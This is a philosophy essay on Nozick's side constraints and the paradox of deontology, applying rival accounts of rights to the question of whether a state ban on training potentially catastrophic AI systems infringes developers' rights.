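# The Paradox of Deontology and the Regulation of Dangerous AI

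## Rights as limits on action and rights as goals

Deontology is a family of moral views on which some acts are wrong even when they would bring about more good than any alternative. Most deontologists hold, for instance, that nobody may murder one stranger to stop someone else from murdering five. The paradox of deontology is the puzzle of how this can be right. If what matters is that people not murder each other, it seems strange to forbid a murder that would reduce the total number of murders. Robert Nozick raised the puzzle in the 1970s, and Samuel Scheffler later gave it its best-known formulation. It is hardest for people who base their politics on rights, libertarians most of all, since they judge everything a state does by whether it respects individual rights.

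If a government forbids a company to train an AI system that might kill everyone, the directors may object that they have attacked nobody, that they own the computers and the engineers work for them by agreement, and that officials who stop them under threat of prison violate their liberty. The officials may reply that they are committing one rights violation to prevent the billions that extinction would involve. This reply relies on a view that Nozick denied, that a state that cares about rights should minimize the total number of violations, whoever commits them.

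Fear of losing control usually motivates such a ban. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with control extremely costly or impossible to regain. Some experts find it plausible that this could lead to human extinction, while others expect that AI will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the danger in time. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, thinks existential catastrophe is the "most likely outcome" of the current path, in a statement quoted in Joey Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute sees no reliable proof that current safety methods will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control,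 calls for global action* (2026). The proposed regulations vary considerably in severity. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the British Prime Minister's Office called for developers (the companies and groups that train the most capable systems) to be open about risks, report incidents quickly and accept checks by independent experts. In the United States, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill unveiled in September 2026, would pause advanced AI development until a new agency has set rules, and would ban superintelligence outright, with up to 20 years in prison for offenders. The bill's definition of superintelligence covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, but also any system that matches human abilities across a broad range of tasks, whether or not it is dangerous.

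### Rights, infringements and violations

A right, as the term is used here, is a claim that one person holds against others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights*, A has a claim that B do something if and only if B has a duty to A to do it. The duty may be to refrain from acting, so a person's right against assault amounts to everyone else's duty not to assault that person. A liberty to do something is only the absence of a duty not to do it. An everyday right, such as the right to paint one's own bedroom, usually combines a liberty and a claim: the owner has no duty not to paint, and the neighbours have a duty not to stop the painting. Libertarians care chiefly about negative rights, which others respect by not interfering, and much less about positive rights, which entitle the holder to goods or services.

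A rights-holder is a being that others can wrong, and here the term covers every living person. The billions of people the officials count are therefore alive now and do not include descendants who would never be born.

Like the right to paint a bedroom, the directors' complaint combines a liberty and a claim. They think they have no duty not to train the system and that officials have a duty to let them. The liberty is the weaker part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* explains that, on Nozick's view, people are at liberty to do whatever does not transgress the enforceable claims of others. If training the system would transgress someone's claim not to die at the company's hands, the directors never had the liberty they are defending. Whether a *risk* of death transgresses that claim is a separate and harder question.

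*Some Ruminations on Rights*, a 1977 article by Judith Jarvis Thomson, distinguishes infringing a right from violating it, though ordinary English treats the two words as synonyms. To infringe a right is to bring about something the holder had a right should not happen, and to violate it is to do so wrongly. In Thomson's example, a child will die without a certain drug, and the only supply within reach is in a locked box on the porch of an owner who is out of town and cannot be contacted. Rescuers who break the box open infringe the owner's property rights but do not violate them, because it is not wrong to break the box to save the child's life. Thomson argues that the owner still has those rights, since the rescuers must afterwards offer to pay for at least part of the damage. It is hard to see why they would owe anything if the owner had no right that they leave the box alone. The rescue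 would be wrong if it infringed a stronger right, so the rescuers would have to let the child die if the only alternative were to kill the owner.

Nozick writes "violate" where Thomson would write "infringe", and elsewhere he speaks of "boundary crossings". Thomson saw that his theory needs the wider word. A rule against *wrongly* infringing rights (violating them, in Thomson's sense) excludes only what was already wrong, so it needs no libertarian theory to defend it. The stronger rule is that nobody may infringe a right at all, or almost never. The officials might therefore follow Thomson and argue that they infringe the company's rights without violating them, as the rescuers did with the box. This defence is coherent, and Thomson thinks it "plain as day" that property rights are not absolute, but a libertarian who takes rights to be absolute has no reason to accept it.

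The last pair of terms, agent-relative and agent-neutral, separates moral rules that give each person a different aim from those that give everyone the same aim. "Each parent must care for her own children" is agent-relative, since it tells Fred to look after Fred's children and Hema to look after Hema's. "Everyone must ensure that parents care for their children" is agent-neutral. Fred might serve that shared aim best by neglecting his own children for a month while he persuades three negligent neighbours to look after theirs. Hammerton (2018), in *Distinguishing Agent-Relativity from Agent-Neutrality*, traces this way of drawing the distinction to Derek Parfit and applies it to killing. "Each agent must not kill innocent people" is agent-relative and forbids Fred to kill an innocent person even if that is the only way to prevent several killings by others. "Each agent must minimize the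 killing of innocent people" is agent-neutral and requires Fred to kill in that situation.

David McNaughton and Piers Rawling try to make this distinction exact by writing every rule in the form "each person x must ensure that …" and checking whether x has to appear again after those words. It does in "x must ensure that x does not kill", but not in "x must ensure that nobody kills". Hammerton thinks this is on the right track but mistranslates some rules. For example, an assassin whose bullet misses has not killed, but it would be odd to say he *ensured* that he did not. Parfit's rougher version is enough for the rules at issue between the officials and the directors.

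### Nozick's puzzle about the state

The American philosopher Nozick (1938–2002) became widely known through *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), which defends a minimal state, limited to protecting people against force, theft and fraud and to enforcing contracts. To defend it, he first has to address an even smaller state.

Nozick's ultraminimal state keeps a monopoly on force, except for what people need for immediate self-defence, but protects only those who buy a protection policy. The minimal state adds tax-funded vouchers with which everyone can buy a policy. Someone might support the ultraminimal state and oppose the vouchers, holding that protecting rights is so important that a state may do nothing else, and that every further function violates rights. Yet this person would accept leaving the rights of the poor unprotected. Nozick asks how anyone could support that in the name of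 rights.

Nozick answers that the question rests on the assumption that a moral concern can only work as a goal, a state of affairs for people to bring about. The assumption looks optional once stated, but it is easy to make without noticing. Nozick finds it in a popular repair of utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall. Critics object that utilitarianism would have an innocent man punished if that kept a vengeful crowd from wrecking a neighbourhood. The natural repair is to also count violations of rights as bad in themselves. Nozick thinks this puts rights into the theory in the wrong place. He calls the result a "utilitarianism of rights", in which violations take over the role of happiness and the aim is to keep their weighted total as low as possible.

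The structure is simple enough to write down. For each act open to an agent, count the violations of each kind that will happen if the agent does it, no matter who commits them. Call these numbers n₁, n₂ and so on, and give each kind a weight for its gravity, w₁, w₂ and so on. The right act is the one that makes the total

w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + w₃n₃ + …

as small as it can be.

The case of the crowd is also a counterexample to a utilitarianism of rights. Nozick imagines a mob, enraged by a crime, that is burning and killing its way through part of a town. Someone could appease it by punishing a person he knows to be innocent. This would violate that person's rights, but the mob would violate many more, so a utilitarian of rights has to approve. In Thomson's version, a sheriff knows that a lynch mob will hang five people unless he frames one person for a murder. Framing that person is a *minimizing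 violation*, one that violates a person's right in order to prevent a greater total of violations by others. Thomson rejects most of what Nozick builds on rights, but she agrees with him here. She points out that once a utilitarian counts infringements as bad, any case in which an agent must infringe one right to stop others from infringing more will count against the theory.

Nozick instead treats rights as *side constraints*, which limit what an agent may do in pursuit of any goal. A side-constraint view first rules out every act in which the agent would infringe a right. The agent may then choose among the remaining acts by any standard, including the weighted sum above. Someone who accepts side constraints can therefore care a great deal about how many violations occur and work to reduce them, as long as that work does not infringe a right. On this view, the sheriff may guard the jail,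 call for help or reason with the mob, but he may not frame anyone.

One could try to express side constraints as a goal by having each person treat their own violations as infinitely bad, so that no number of violations by others could outweigh them. Nozick considers this in a footnote and dismisses it as a gimmick because it puts the words "my doing" into what was supposed to be a common goal. The rule becomes agent-relative, even though it is still written as a sum. In the same footnote, he declines to settle whether side constraints give way when the alternative is "catastrophic moral horror".

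For a utilitarian of rights, the quarrel between the officials and the directors is almost trivial. There are about eight billion people alive, so even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction comes to eight thousand expected deaths. If each death counts as a violation, almost any restriction that removed the chance would lower the total. But the same reasoning would just as readily justify worse things, such as framing an innocent researcher for a crime to frighten the others into quitting. Someone who holds rights to be side constraints must first ask whether the restriction infringes one of the company's rights, and the size of the danger cannot settle that. If it does, the state must rule the restriction out, however many lives are at risk, unless there is an exception for catastrophe. If it does not, the restriction remains permissible, and the billions of lives at risk are an excellent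 reason to choose it.

The supporter of the ultraminimal state can now defend the position consistently. The defense requires a conception of rights on which forcing people to contribute to someone else's welfare violates their rights, but failing to give people what they need, including protection, does not. It also requires that the state's monopoly on force not itself violate rights. Under these conditions, a person can hold that nobody should violate rights and still refuse to tax some people to protect others. Nozick notes that a consistent position may still be unacceptable.

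### The separateness of persons

Even if it is consistent to treat rights as limits on action, we still need a reason to do so. Nozick himself asks why, if it matters so much that nobody infringe rights, we shouldn't make that the goal. He replies with Kant's idea that individuals are ends and not merely means. A tool, for example, might be lent on the condition that the borrower not use it in a certain way unless the gain is above a specified amount. It is still a tool, even with respect to that use. It stops being a tool in that respect only if nothing can override the condition. Kant's principle requires each agent always to treat humanity as an end. A utilitarian of rights would have to change it to require agents to minimize the treatment of people as mere means, and an agent could obey that version by using one person as a mere means to prevent more such treatment.

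This view rests on the claim that people are separate individuals. Individuals often accept a burden for a greater benefit, as when they go to the dentist to avoid worse pain later or save money for old age. Nozick argues that this reasoning does not justify burdening some people so that others gain more. The patient who goes to the dentist is also the one spared the toothache, but when a state sacrifices one person for others, no larger being exists that both loses and gains. The victim has only one life and gets no compensating good from the sacrifice. Nobody may force this on him, Nozick writes, "least of all a state or government that claims his allegiance". On his view, officials have no special exemption because, as the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* explains, people acting as a group may not do what each of them would be wrong to do alone.

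Nozick's argument counts against one defence the officials in the AI case could give but, so far as I can see from its premises, not against another. If they argue that the directors' loss is small beside humanity's gain, they are adding up gains and losses across separate lives, which Nozick thinks nobody may do. But they could instead argue that they are acting on behalf of a single person. Each person on earth is also separate, with one life, and has a claim that the developers not kill him or her. An official who acts on one such person's behalf does not appeal to a social total.

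Nozick's argument also has gaps. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on Nozick, he makes his task too easy by attributing to the utilitarian a belief in a social entity. A utilitarian can instead hold that it is rational to keep losses as low as possible, whoever bears them, and that going to the dentist is the special case in which only one person is involved. To answer this, Nozick needs the stronger claim that gains can make up for losses only within the same life. Even that is not quite enough. If no gain to others makes up for my loss, then nobody can justify my sacrifice by pointing to the gain. But it does not follow that whoever imposes the sacrifice wrongs me, which a side constraint requires. Nozick asserts both that the sacrifice is unjustified and that it wrongs me, and does not seem to notice that these are different claims. He does grant that arguments against maximizing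 fall short of establishing side constraints, because moral theories may have other structures that nobody has worked out yet.

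## The paradox of deontology and the answers to it

The separateness of persons explains why officials may not justify one person's loss by another's gain. It does less to explain why someone may not commit one wrong to prevent several of the same kind. Nozick himself asks whether it is irrational to respect a constraint when violating it once would prevent several other violations.

Suppose five murderers are each about to kill a different victim. Ruth can stop all five, but only by murdering a sixth person, who has no connection with any of them. If she refuses, there will be five murders instead of one. Nearly all deontologists think she must refuse. The ordinary reasoning is that Ruth has the same obligation not to murder as the five do, and that preventing their violations does not justify committing one herself. *Paradox of Deontology* (Hurley, 2013) gives this reasoning for a case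 with two other wrongdoers.

Scheffler set out his version of the problem in his 1982 book *The Rejection of Consequentialism* and restated it three years later in *Agent-Centred Restrictions, Rationality, and the Virtues*, a reply to the philosopher Philippa Foot. An agent-centred restriction, Scheffler's name for a constraint of this kind, is roughly one that it is sometimes wrong to violate even when a violation would minimize the total violations "of the very same restriction" and have no other morally relevant consequences. Applied to murder, his argument runs as follows:

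1. Murders are bad, in the modest sense that it is morally preferable that none occur than that any do.
2. Other things being equal, fewer murders are better than more.
3. It is rational, other things being equal, to choose the option that better achieves what one accepts as desirable.
4. So it is rational for Ruth to commit one murder to prevent five, and a morality that forbids this looks irrational.

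Scheffler calls the third step *maximizing rationality*. He denies that it assumes consequentialism, the view that the right act is always the one with the best overall outcome, because people reason this way everywhere. Someone who wants to spend less on rent and chooses the cheaper of two identical flats is maximizing, and so is an egoist who cares only for himself. Scheffler therefore thinks the restrictions set common-sense morality against common-sense rationality, but he does not think this refutes them. Their defenders could show that the clash is only apparent, or that human rationality includes more than maximizing.

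### Liberty against lives

In the five-murders case, the weights in Nozick's weighted total make no difference. If each murder has weight w, the total is 5w if Ruth refuses to murder and w if she commits the murder, so committing it gives the lower total for any positive w.

A ban on training dangerous AI systems is a different kind of case, since the officials would restrict liberty in order to prevent deaths. One could describe restrictions and killings alike as breaches of a single constraint, "do not violate anyone's rights", but a utilitarian of rights would still need to know how much worse one breach is than the other. Suppose the ban restricts N people and prevents D expected deaths. If a killing has weight k and a restriction has weight r, the ban lowers the total only when

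k × D > r × N, or equivalently k ÷ r > N ÷ D.

Suppose the ban stops 100,000 people from doing the work they have chosen. With eight billion people alive, the answer depends on how much the ban reduces the chance of extinction.

| Chance of extinction removed | Expected deaths prevented | How many times graver than one restriction a killing must be |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 80 million | more than 1/800 |
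| 1 in a million | 8,000 | more than 12.5 |
| 1 in a billion | 8 | more than 12,500 |

In the top row, the ban lowers the total even for someone who thinks losing one's chosen work is hundreds of times worse than being killed. In the middle row, it lowers the total for anyone who thinks a killing is at least thirteen times as bad as a restriction, as almost everybody would. In the bottom row, the result depends on whether one life is worth 12,500 interrupted careers, and reasonable people could disagree about that.

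Extreme weights remove the dispute, but their implications are hard to accept. If no number of restrictions could be as bad as one killing, officials would have to impose any restriction that reduced the danger at all, on everybody if necessary, whereas if no number of killings could be as bad as one restriction, they could never impose any. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) considers a view that ranks the fulfilment of rights by moral importance, but we would have to decide how to weigh killings against restrictions before using any such ranking to judge the ban. The table also counts every death in an extinction as a violation, which a company that took a risk without meaning harm would contest.

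Ruth would have to do something as terrible as what she would prevent, whereas officials who halt a training run do something much milder. A defence of constraints that explains why Ruth must refuse might therefore not explain why the officials must.

### The status of a person nobody may sacrifice

Frances Kamm grants that murders are bad and that fewer are better, but denies that Ruth may therefore commit one. On Kamm's account, people are *inviolable*, meaning that their moral status forbids others to harm them even to spare more people the same harm.

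Her account depends on the difference between what happens to people and what others may do to them. If morality permitted Ruth to murder the sixth person, then everyone, including the five, could permissibly be murdered whenever that prevented more murders. If morality forbids it, the five still die, but everyone, including them, has a status that rules out such treatment. Ruth can reduce the number of murders by committing one, but she cannot make people more inviolable, because their status depends on which acts are permissible, and nothing she does changes that.

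This explains how someone could care deeply about inviolability and still refuse to minimize murders. Kamm goes further and says that inviolability benefits people, and that a world with inviolable people is in one sense better because the creatures in it matter more. Thomas Nagel defends a similar idea, but accepts that inviolability has to be valuable enough to outweigh some increase in the chance of suffering the harm.

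Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen (*In What Way are Constraints Paradoxical?*, 1999) objects that even if it would be good for people to be inviolable, that does not show that they are. He also questions Kamm's claim that people would be less significant if others could permissibly harm them. If it were still wrong to harm a person for the sake of lions, people would still rank above lions. Their significance would have fallen only if there were measurable distances between ranks, and he doubts that our intuitions are that precise.

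He later added a deeper objection. A being's status could depend on the strength of its claim to be saved as well as on its inviolability. If Ruth may murder the sixth person, each of the five has a claim to rescue strong enough to justify killing someone. If she must refuse, each has a weaker claim to rescue but stronger protection against being sacrificed. Kamm needs a reason to think that this protection raises people's status more than the stronger claim to rescue would. If she insists that our worth consists in inviolability, she assumes what someone who favours minimizing violations denies.

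After the objection, Kamm's position is still coherent but unproven. It is also most persuasive when applied to killing and torture. Officials who forbid a director to train a model restrict his freedom without killing him, so it takes a further argument to show that a status high enough to rule out murder also rules out the ban.

### A different ranking for each agent

Some philosophers accept that it is rational to bring about the best outcome, but they think value is agent-relative, so outcomes do not have the same ranking for everyone. From Ruth's standpoint, one murder that she commits is worse than five that others commit, so she brings about the best outcome, as ranked from her position, by refusing to murder.

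A case from Mark Schroeder shows why the ranking has to differ between agents. Hans, Franz and Jens can each kill someone to prevent the other two from killing. Suppose everyone shares a single ranking and the right act is always the one that leads to the best outcome. If Hans must not kill, then "Franz and Jens kill" has to rank above "only Hans kills". But "only Jens kills" surely ranks above "Franz and Jens kill", since it contains one killing fewer, so it also ranks above "only Hans kills". Jens must not kill either, so the same reasoning puts "only Hans kills" above "only Jens kills", which is a contradiction. Emet, in *Agent-Relative Restrictions and Agent-Relative Value*, likewise holds that a theory that tells agents to bring about the best outcome cannot capture such restrictions if it gives everyone the same ranking.

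This answer needs to specify how much worse a murder Ruth commits is than one committed by someone else. In a footnote, Nozick considered giving infinite weight to one's own violations, but this has problems beyond the gimmickry he complained of. If Ruth can avoid breaking two promises only by breaking one, both options have infinite weight, so comparing the totals gives her no reason to choose the smaller wrong. Infinite weight would also forbid Thomson's rescuers to break open the box of medicine, since infringing the owner's property right would outweigh any number of deaths. A finite weight avoids these problems, but the constraint then no longer applies once enough murders would be prevented. If a murder she commits counts ten times as much as one committed by someone else, Ruth must not commit one to prevent five but must commit one to prevent eleven.

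Scheffler's objection is that the personal aim seems to get its importance from the shared one. It matters that Ruth not murder because murder is morally objectionable whoever commits it. If that is the whole reason, he argues, it is puzzling that she should put avoiding murder herself ahead of reducing the total number of murders. A defender has to find some further reason for the restriction. In his book, Scheffler defended a prerogative that lets people give extra weight to their own projects, so they do not always have to minimize violations. This explains why Ruth is not *required* to murder the sixth person, but not why she is *forbidden* to, and he could find no convincing argument for that prohibition.

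Another problem arises when one person's acts at different times conflict. Suppose Ruth herself poisoned five people yesterday, and today she can get them the antidote only by murdering a sixth. If her aim is to commit as few murders as possible, she should do it, because she will then have committed one murder instead of five. Most deontologists think she still may not. As Lippert-Rasmussen notes, citing Kamm, constraints are relative to times as well as to agents, so nobody may violate a right now to avoid violating more rights of the same kind later. One could repair the ranking by giving Ruth a new aim at every moment, that she not murder *now*, but that aim is hard to distinguish from a plain prohibition.

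### Constraints that set no goal

Lippert-Rasmussen concludes that a constraint is a plain prohibition. Someone who accepts a constraint against murder accepts that they must not murder, but this does not commit them to the goal that there be few murders, or even that they commit few themselves. Since maximizing rationality concerns only the best way to achieve goals a person already has, it does not conflict with constraints. Deontologists may want fewer murders for other reasons, such as the suffering murder causes, and respecting the constraint may serve that goal less well, but the goal does not come from the constraint. Hammerton's *Deontic Constraints are Maximizing Rules* (2020) defends the opposite reading.

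Foot had attacked the same step in the argument, the claim that fewer murders are better, by way of the virtues. A benevolent person wants people to suffer less harm, but may compare outcomes only among the acts that justice allows. Foot held that once justice forbids an act, it makes no clear sense to ask whether the act and its results would be a "better state of affairs". Scheffler doubts this, because non-consequentialists understand what it means to say that violating someone's rights would produce better results overall, and many moral dilemmas consist of that thought. He adds that the paradox does not depend on the phrase "state of affairs", since one can ask how it can be wrong to minimize morally objectionable conduct. Lippert-Rasmussen answers that Scheffler has avoided the words but kept the concept, much as someone can mention that a marathon ended two hours ago without using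 the word "event".

Scheffler's better objection is that deontologists must regard violations as objectionable from some standpoint wider than the agent's own. Otherwise, he argues, they cannot explain why a person should refrain from a murder that would benefit him. An egoist faces no paradox because he has no such standpoint. He wants the most for himself and is content for others to have less. Deontologists do say it is bad when strangers murder strangers, so they face the question about Ruth again.

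This objection moves too quickly from a reason against murder to a goal of fewer murders. If a right is a claim that one person holds against another, then Ruth's reason not to murder the sixth person is that she owes it to him not to. That reason holds even when murder would profit her, and it does not depend on any view about how many murders there should be. Ruth also owes it to each of the five not to murder them, and she will not. Their would-be murderers are the ones about to violate their rights. Kamm similarly says that disregarding what a right requires shows disrespect for it. Lippert-Rasmussen replies that, if this is merely how she chooses to use the word "respect", she has solved the puzzle by definition.

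Ulrike Heuer reaches a similar position by asking which constraints are puzzling. She separates two questions that writers on the subject often treat as one. The first is why people may not violate a restriction meant to preserve lives when doing so would preserve more lives. The second is why they may not violate a restriction when doing so would reduce the number of violations of it. A runaway trolley cannot violate a restriction on killing, so trolley cases raise only the first question. Heuer finds that promises, which also create agent-centred restrictions, are surprisingly easy to explain. If Ruth has promised to meet a friend, she may not stand him up so that five strangers will keep their appointments, because her promise gave her a duty to her friend, not a general duty to get promises kept. Heuer infers that the puzzle comes from the ethics of killing and not from the idea of a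 restriction.

Her argument answers the charge that constraints as such are irrational, since that charge would make promises irrational too. It helps less with Ruth's case, because five people who are about to die have far more at stake than five strangers who miss their appointments, and it is hard to believe that this makes no difference to Ruth's duty to the sixth.

### Bruns on standing and what happens to people

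Bruns (2021), in the doctoral thesis *The Paradox of Deontology*, thinks earlier answers go wrong here. He argues that the paradox is two puzzles. The *rationality paradox* concerns consistency. Whatever makes murder wrong seems to make fewer murders preferable to more, so it is odd to forbid the murder that reduces the total. To answer this, a deontologist has to identify some value that minimizing murders does not promote. But the more successfully she does so, the more exposed she is to the *value paradox*, which is that when several people are about to suffer the harm in question, it seems morally inappropriate to care about anything other than reducing that harm.

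Agent-relative value illustrates the difficulty. If Ruth's deepest moral concern is her own conduct, her refusal is consistent, but she also looks like someone who let five people die to avoid doing wrong herself. Kamm's account doesn't make her look self-concerned, but Bruns thinks it faces a value paradox of its own. It is not obvious that a status, however high, should matter more than the lives of the five people who hold it.

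Bruns extends Kamm's solution with a view he calls *hyperinviolability*. The view is agent-neutral because it grounds the constraint in the possible victim's status, which gives everyone a reason, rather than in the agent's special relation to her own acts. Its main claim is that morality gives the standing of persons priority over the significance of what happens to them. So the sixth person's protection is not weighed on the same scale as the deaths of the five, because it expresses the standing that each of the six has, whereas the deaths are something that happens to the five.

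The argument depends entirely on the priority claim, and a critic will ask why she should accept it. If standing matters because people matter, their survival would seem to matter for the same reason. Bruns gives reasons for accepting constraints, but he aims above all to show that a theory containing them is internally coherent, and he does not claim to convince a committed utilitarian. He makes a good case for coherence, since someone who accepts the priority claim can answer both of his puzzles.

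### What a bystander should hope

Kieran Setiya's 2018 article "Must Consequentialists Kill?" argues that if it would be wrong for Ruth to harm one person for the benefit of others, the rest of us should not want her to do it. According to Chappell's *Iterating Badness in the Paradox of Deontology* (2017), Setiya takes this as evidence against the orthodox view that constraints are agent-relative. Everyone can share the preference that Ruth refrain, because its content does not depend on who holds it. Setiya concludes that even an agent-neutral consequentialist can respect constraints, by ranking the murder Ruth would commit as a worse outcome than the five. Cox and Hammerton's *Setiya on consequentialism and constraints* (2021) replies that this proposal fails to capture some features of constraints.

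Richard Yetter Chappell, a consequentialist, accepts Setiya's principle about bystanders and turns it against deontology. He first set out the argument in *A New Paradox of Deontology* (2020) and improved it in *The Cost of Constraints* (2021). It compares four outcomes, all of which begin with five murderers about to act:

- *Five Killings.* Ruth does nothing and the five murders go ahead.
- *One Killing to Prevent Five.* Ruth kills the sixth person, and this stops the other murders.
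- *Failed Prevention.* Ruth kills the sixth person in order to stop the others, but the plan fails and all six die.
- *Six Killings.* Ruth kills the sixth person for fun, and all six die.

A deontologist who accepts Setiya's principle has to prefer Five Killings to One Killing to Prevent Five. Chappell does not object to this, since doing so would beg the question. He then points out that, once Ruth has killed the sixth person, everyone should hope very strongly that her plan works, because if it fails, five more people die and nobody gains anything. So One Killing to Prevent Five must be *vastly* preferable to Failed Prevention, meaning by more than the difference that one ordinary murder makes. Failed Prevention is no worse than Six Killings, because the same people die and Ruth at least meant well.

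These preferences conflict. Chappell's argument doesn't need an exact scale, but numbers make the conflict easier to see. Suppose each ordinary murder has a badness of 1, so that Five Killings scores 5 and Six Killings scores 6. One Killing to Prevent Five must score more than 5, since the deontologist ranks it below Five Killings. Failed Prevention can score at most 6. The gap between success and failure is therefore less than 1, even though success saves five lives. In *Preference and Prevention* (2022), the abstract of a talk at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, Chappell concludes that constraints are incompatible with taking their violation seriously.

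Setiya anticipated part of this. He argues that when only a wrongful killing could save someone from a threat, the situation is already as bad as if the person were going to die. Ethically speaking, "the damage has been done", and Ruth's killing only adds to it. Chappell replies that if most of the damage is done before the murders take place, preventing them gains little, which is hard to believe.

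One answer is that Failed Prevention is much worse than Six Killings. Suppose an ordinary murder has a badness of 1, and killing a person *as a means* adds 4.5. One Killing to Prevent Five then scores 5.5, which is worse than Five Killings, and Failed Prevention scores 10.5. The gap between success and failure is now 5, as it should be. But the deontologist must say that killing someone in a failed attempt to save five people is worse, by more than four murders, than killing the same person for fun. Chappell thinks no good motive could make an act worse in that way. A deontologist might answer that the act is worse because it uses one person as a tool for others, not because of its motive. Even so, a penalty larger than four murders is hard to defend.

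The other answer is to drop Setiya's principle and say that Ruth must not murder the sixth person but onlookers may hope she does. Chappell's *Why Constraints are Agent Neutral* (2021) makes fun of this position with a character named Ard, who watches a bystander on a footbridge decide whether to push a man in front of a trolley to save five people. Ard shouts at the bystander to push, but when invited to do it himself, he says that would be wrong. Anders, an agent-neutral deontologist, would shout "no" and might tackle the bystander to the ground. Chappell thinks both are mistaken but that Anders is at least consistent.

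Ard's position is less silly than the story suggests. One reader of Chappell's blog imagined six killers who all want to kill for fun, where the sixth's success would incidentally stop the other five. Intuitively, a bystander who has to choose should prefer that the sixth succeed, although nobody thinks the sixth may kill. Chappell agreed, and called this "an interesting puzzle" for his view of what deontologists should say about the other cases. Another reader distinguished preferring *that* something happen from preferring *to* do it. An onlooker can prefer that fewer people die and still not want to be a killer. When Ruth refuses and five people die, such an onlooker can be dismayed at the five murderers. Chappell conceded that this reply is available but was unsure whether it removes the awkwardness.

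A libertarian who believes the danger from AI is real but opposes a ban as a rights violation is in much the same position as Ard. She has to decide whether to hope that officials impose the ban anyway. If they do, then by Chappell's uncontroversial point she should hope very strongly that it works. But if she had also hoped beforehand that they would impose it, her objection would begin to look like a concern about who gets blamed.

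Philosophers dispute whether Anders's alternative is possible. Tom Dougherty proposed an agent-neutral constraint, on which each agent should ensure that no one murders to prevent more murders by others. Hammerton objects with a case in which Tom and Mary are each about to commit such a preventive murder, and you can stop them only by committing one yourself. You cannot ensure that there are none, so the rule gives you no guidance. Amending it to say that you should at least not commit one yourself makes it agent-relative, while amending it to say that you should keep the number as low as possible means it no longer forbids you to murder. Buckland (2021), in *Agent-Relativity and the Status of Deontological Restrictions*, thinks the objection is circular because it assumes that restrictions rest on each agent's special responsibility for his own acts. If they rest on the status of the victim,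 as Kamm and Bruns believe, then the reason not to kill is the same for everyone, even though each person follows it by not killing. Tom and Mary's victims are still unprotected on this view, like the five in Ruth's case, but the reason for refusing to kill is no longer to keep your own hands clean.

### What minimizing would permit

The alternative to these answers is a utilitarianism of rights, which has implications that are hard to accept. Bruns gives two examples. You should not murder your rich uncle to give his money to charity, even if James will otherwise murder two uncles, each half as rich, for the same cause. Nor should you cut up a healthy patient for his organs because a colleague will otherwise cut up two patients who are slightly less healthy. A utilitarian of rights has to approve both murders. Giving different rights different weights does not avoid this, since the wrongs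 are of the same kind.

The numbers in the AI case make this much worse. If reducing the chance of extinction by one in a million prevents 8,000 expected killings, a utilitarian of rights would have to approve killing 7,999 innocent people to achieve it, if there were no gentler way. The victims might be the children of engineers, murdered one at a time until their parents resign. Such a campaign would probably backfire, and a careful utilitarian would count that against it, but on this view that would be the only reason it was wrong.

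According to *The Essential Robert Nozick*, Nozick holds that anyone who rejects side constraints must either reject morality altogether or deny that each person is a unique individual. This is too strong, because a utilitarian of rights accepts moral limits on conduct and can recognize people as separate individuals. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* finds a similar overstatement throughout Nozick's chapter, a slide from "to some extent" to "entirely". One can hold that people have some protection against being sacrificed without holding that it is absolute.

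Defenders of constraints have a simpler reason to refuse. Each of the engineers' children has a claim against the officials that they not kill her, and she threatens nobody. Her death would prevent other deaths, but the people it would save have no claim that she die. She has no duty to give up her life for them, and the officials have no authority to make that sacrifice for her.

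## Whether stopping a rights violation is itself a rights violation

Unlike the engineers' children, a company whose system would kill people does threaten others, and a libertarian who supports the ban can build an argument on that difference:

1. Nobody has a right to violate other people's rights.
2. Building a certain AI system would violate other people's rights.
3. So a state that forbids anyone to build it infringes no right of the builder.
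4. So the state can forbid it without minimizing violations and without an exception for catastrophe.

If the argument is sound, officials who impose the ban are like Ruth when she shoots one of the five murderers to save his victim, not like Ruth when she murders the sixth person. Few deontologists object to shooting the murderer, and it need not count as a minimizing violation, since he has no right that she let him kill his victim.

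The first premise follows from what Nozick takes a right to be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on him, the constraint that binds everyone is against *unprovoked* killing, and people can lose some of the rights they start with through their own conduct. A boxer gives up his right not to be punched when he agrees to a match. On this account, the constraint never protected people in the position of the murderer whom Ruth shoots, so shooting him is not an exception to it.

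The move from there to the third step is harder. A person can lack the liberty to do something and still have a claim that others not stop him by force. A man has no right to break his promise to meet a friend for lunch, but the friend may not drag him to the restaurant. Nozick narrows this gap by counting as rights only claims that people may enforce. But enforcement has limits, and you may not kill a thief to keep your hat. The third step should therefore say that the state infringes no right of the builder *if it uses only the force that the builder's conduct has made him liable to*.

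### Liability and its limits

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) describes two common ways to justify harming someone without consent. One is that the harm is the lesser evil. An engineer may be right to turn a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one workman, but the workman keeps his right not to be killed and the engineer infringes it. The other is that the person is *liable* to the harm, meaning that in the circumstances he has no right against it, usually because of something he has done. For example, someone who kills a jealous attacker to save her own life does not wrong him.

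A lesser evil must be much smaller than the evil it prevents, but the harm done to liable attackers can be larger than the harm it prevents. A woman whom a gang is trying to kill may kill several of its members to save only herself. The victim of a lesser evil, such as the owner of the locked box of medicine, usually has a claim to compensation, and some philosophers think he may also fight back. A liable attacker has no claim to compensation and may not fight back.

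The four-step argument works only if the builder is liable. If the ban is justified only as the lesser evil, the officials still infringe the company's rights. But if a company were about to switch on a system that would certainly kill everyone, it would be absurd for its directors to bill the state for lost profits or claim a right to hold off the inspectors by force. This suggests that the directors are liable, at least when the harm is certain.

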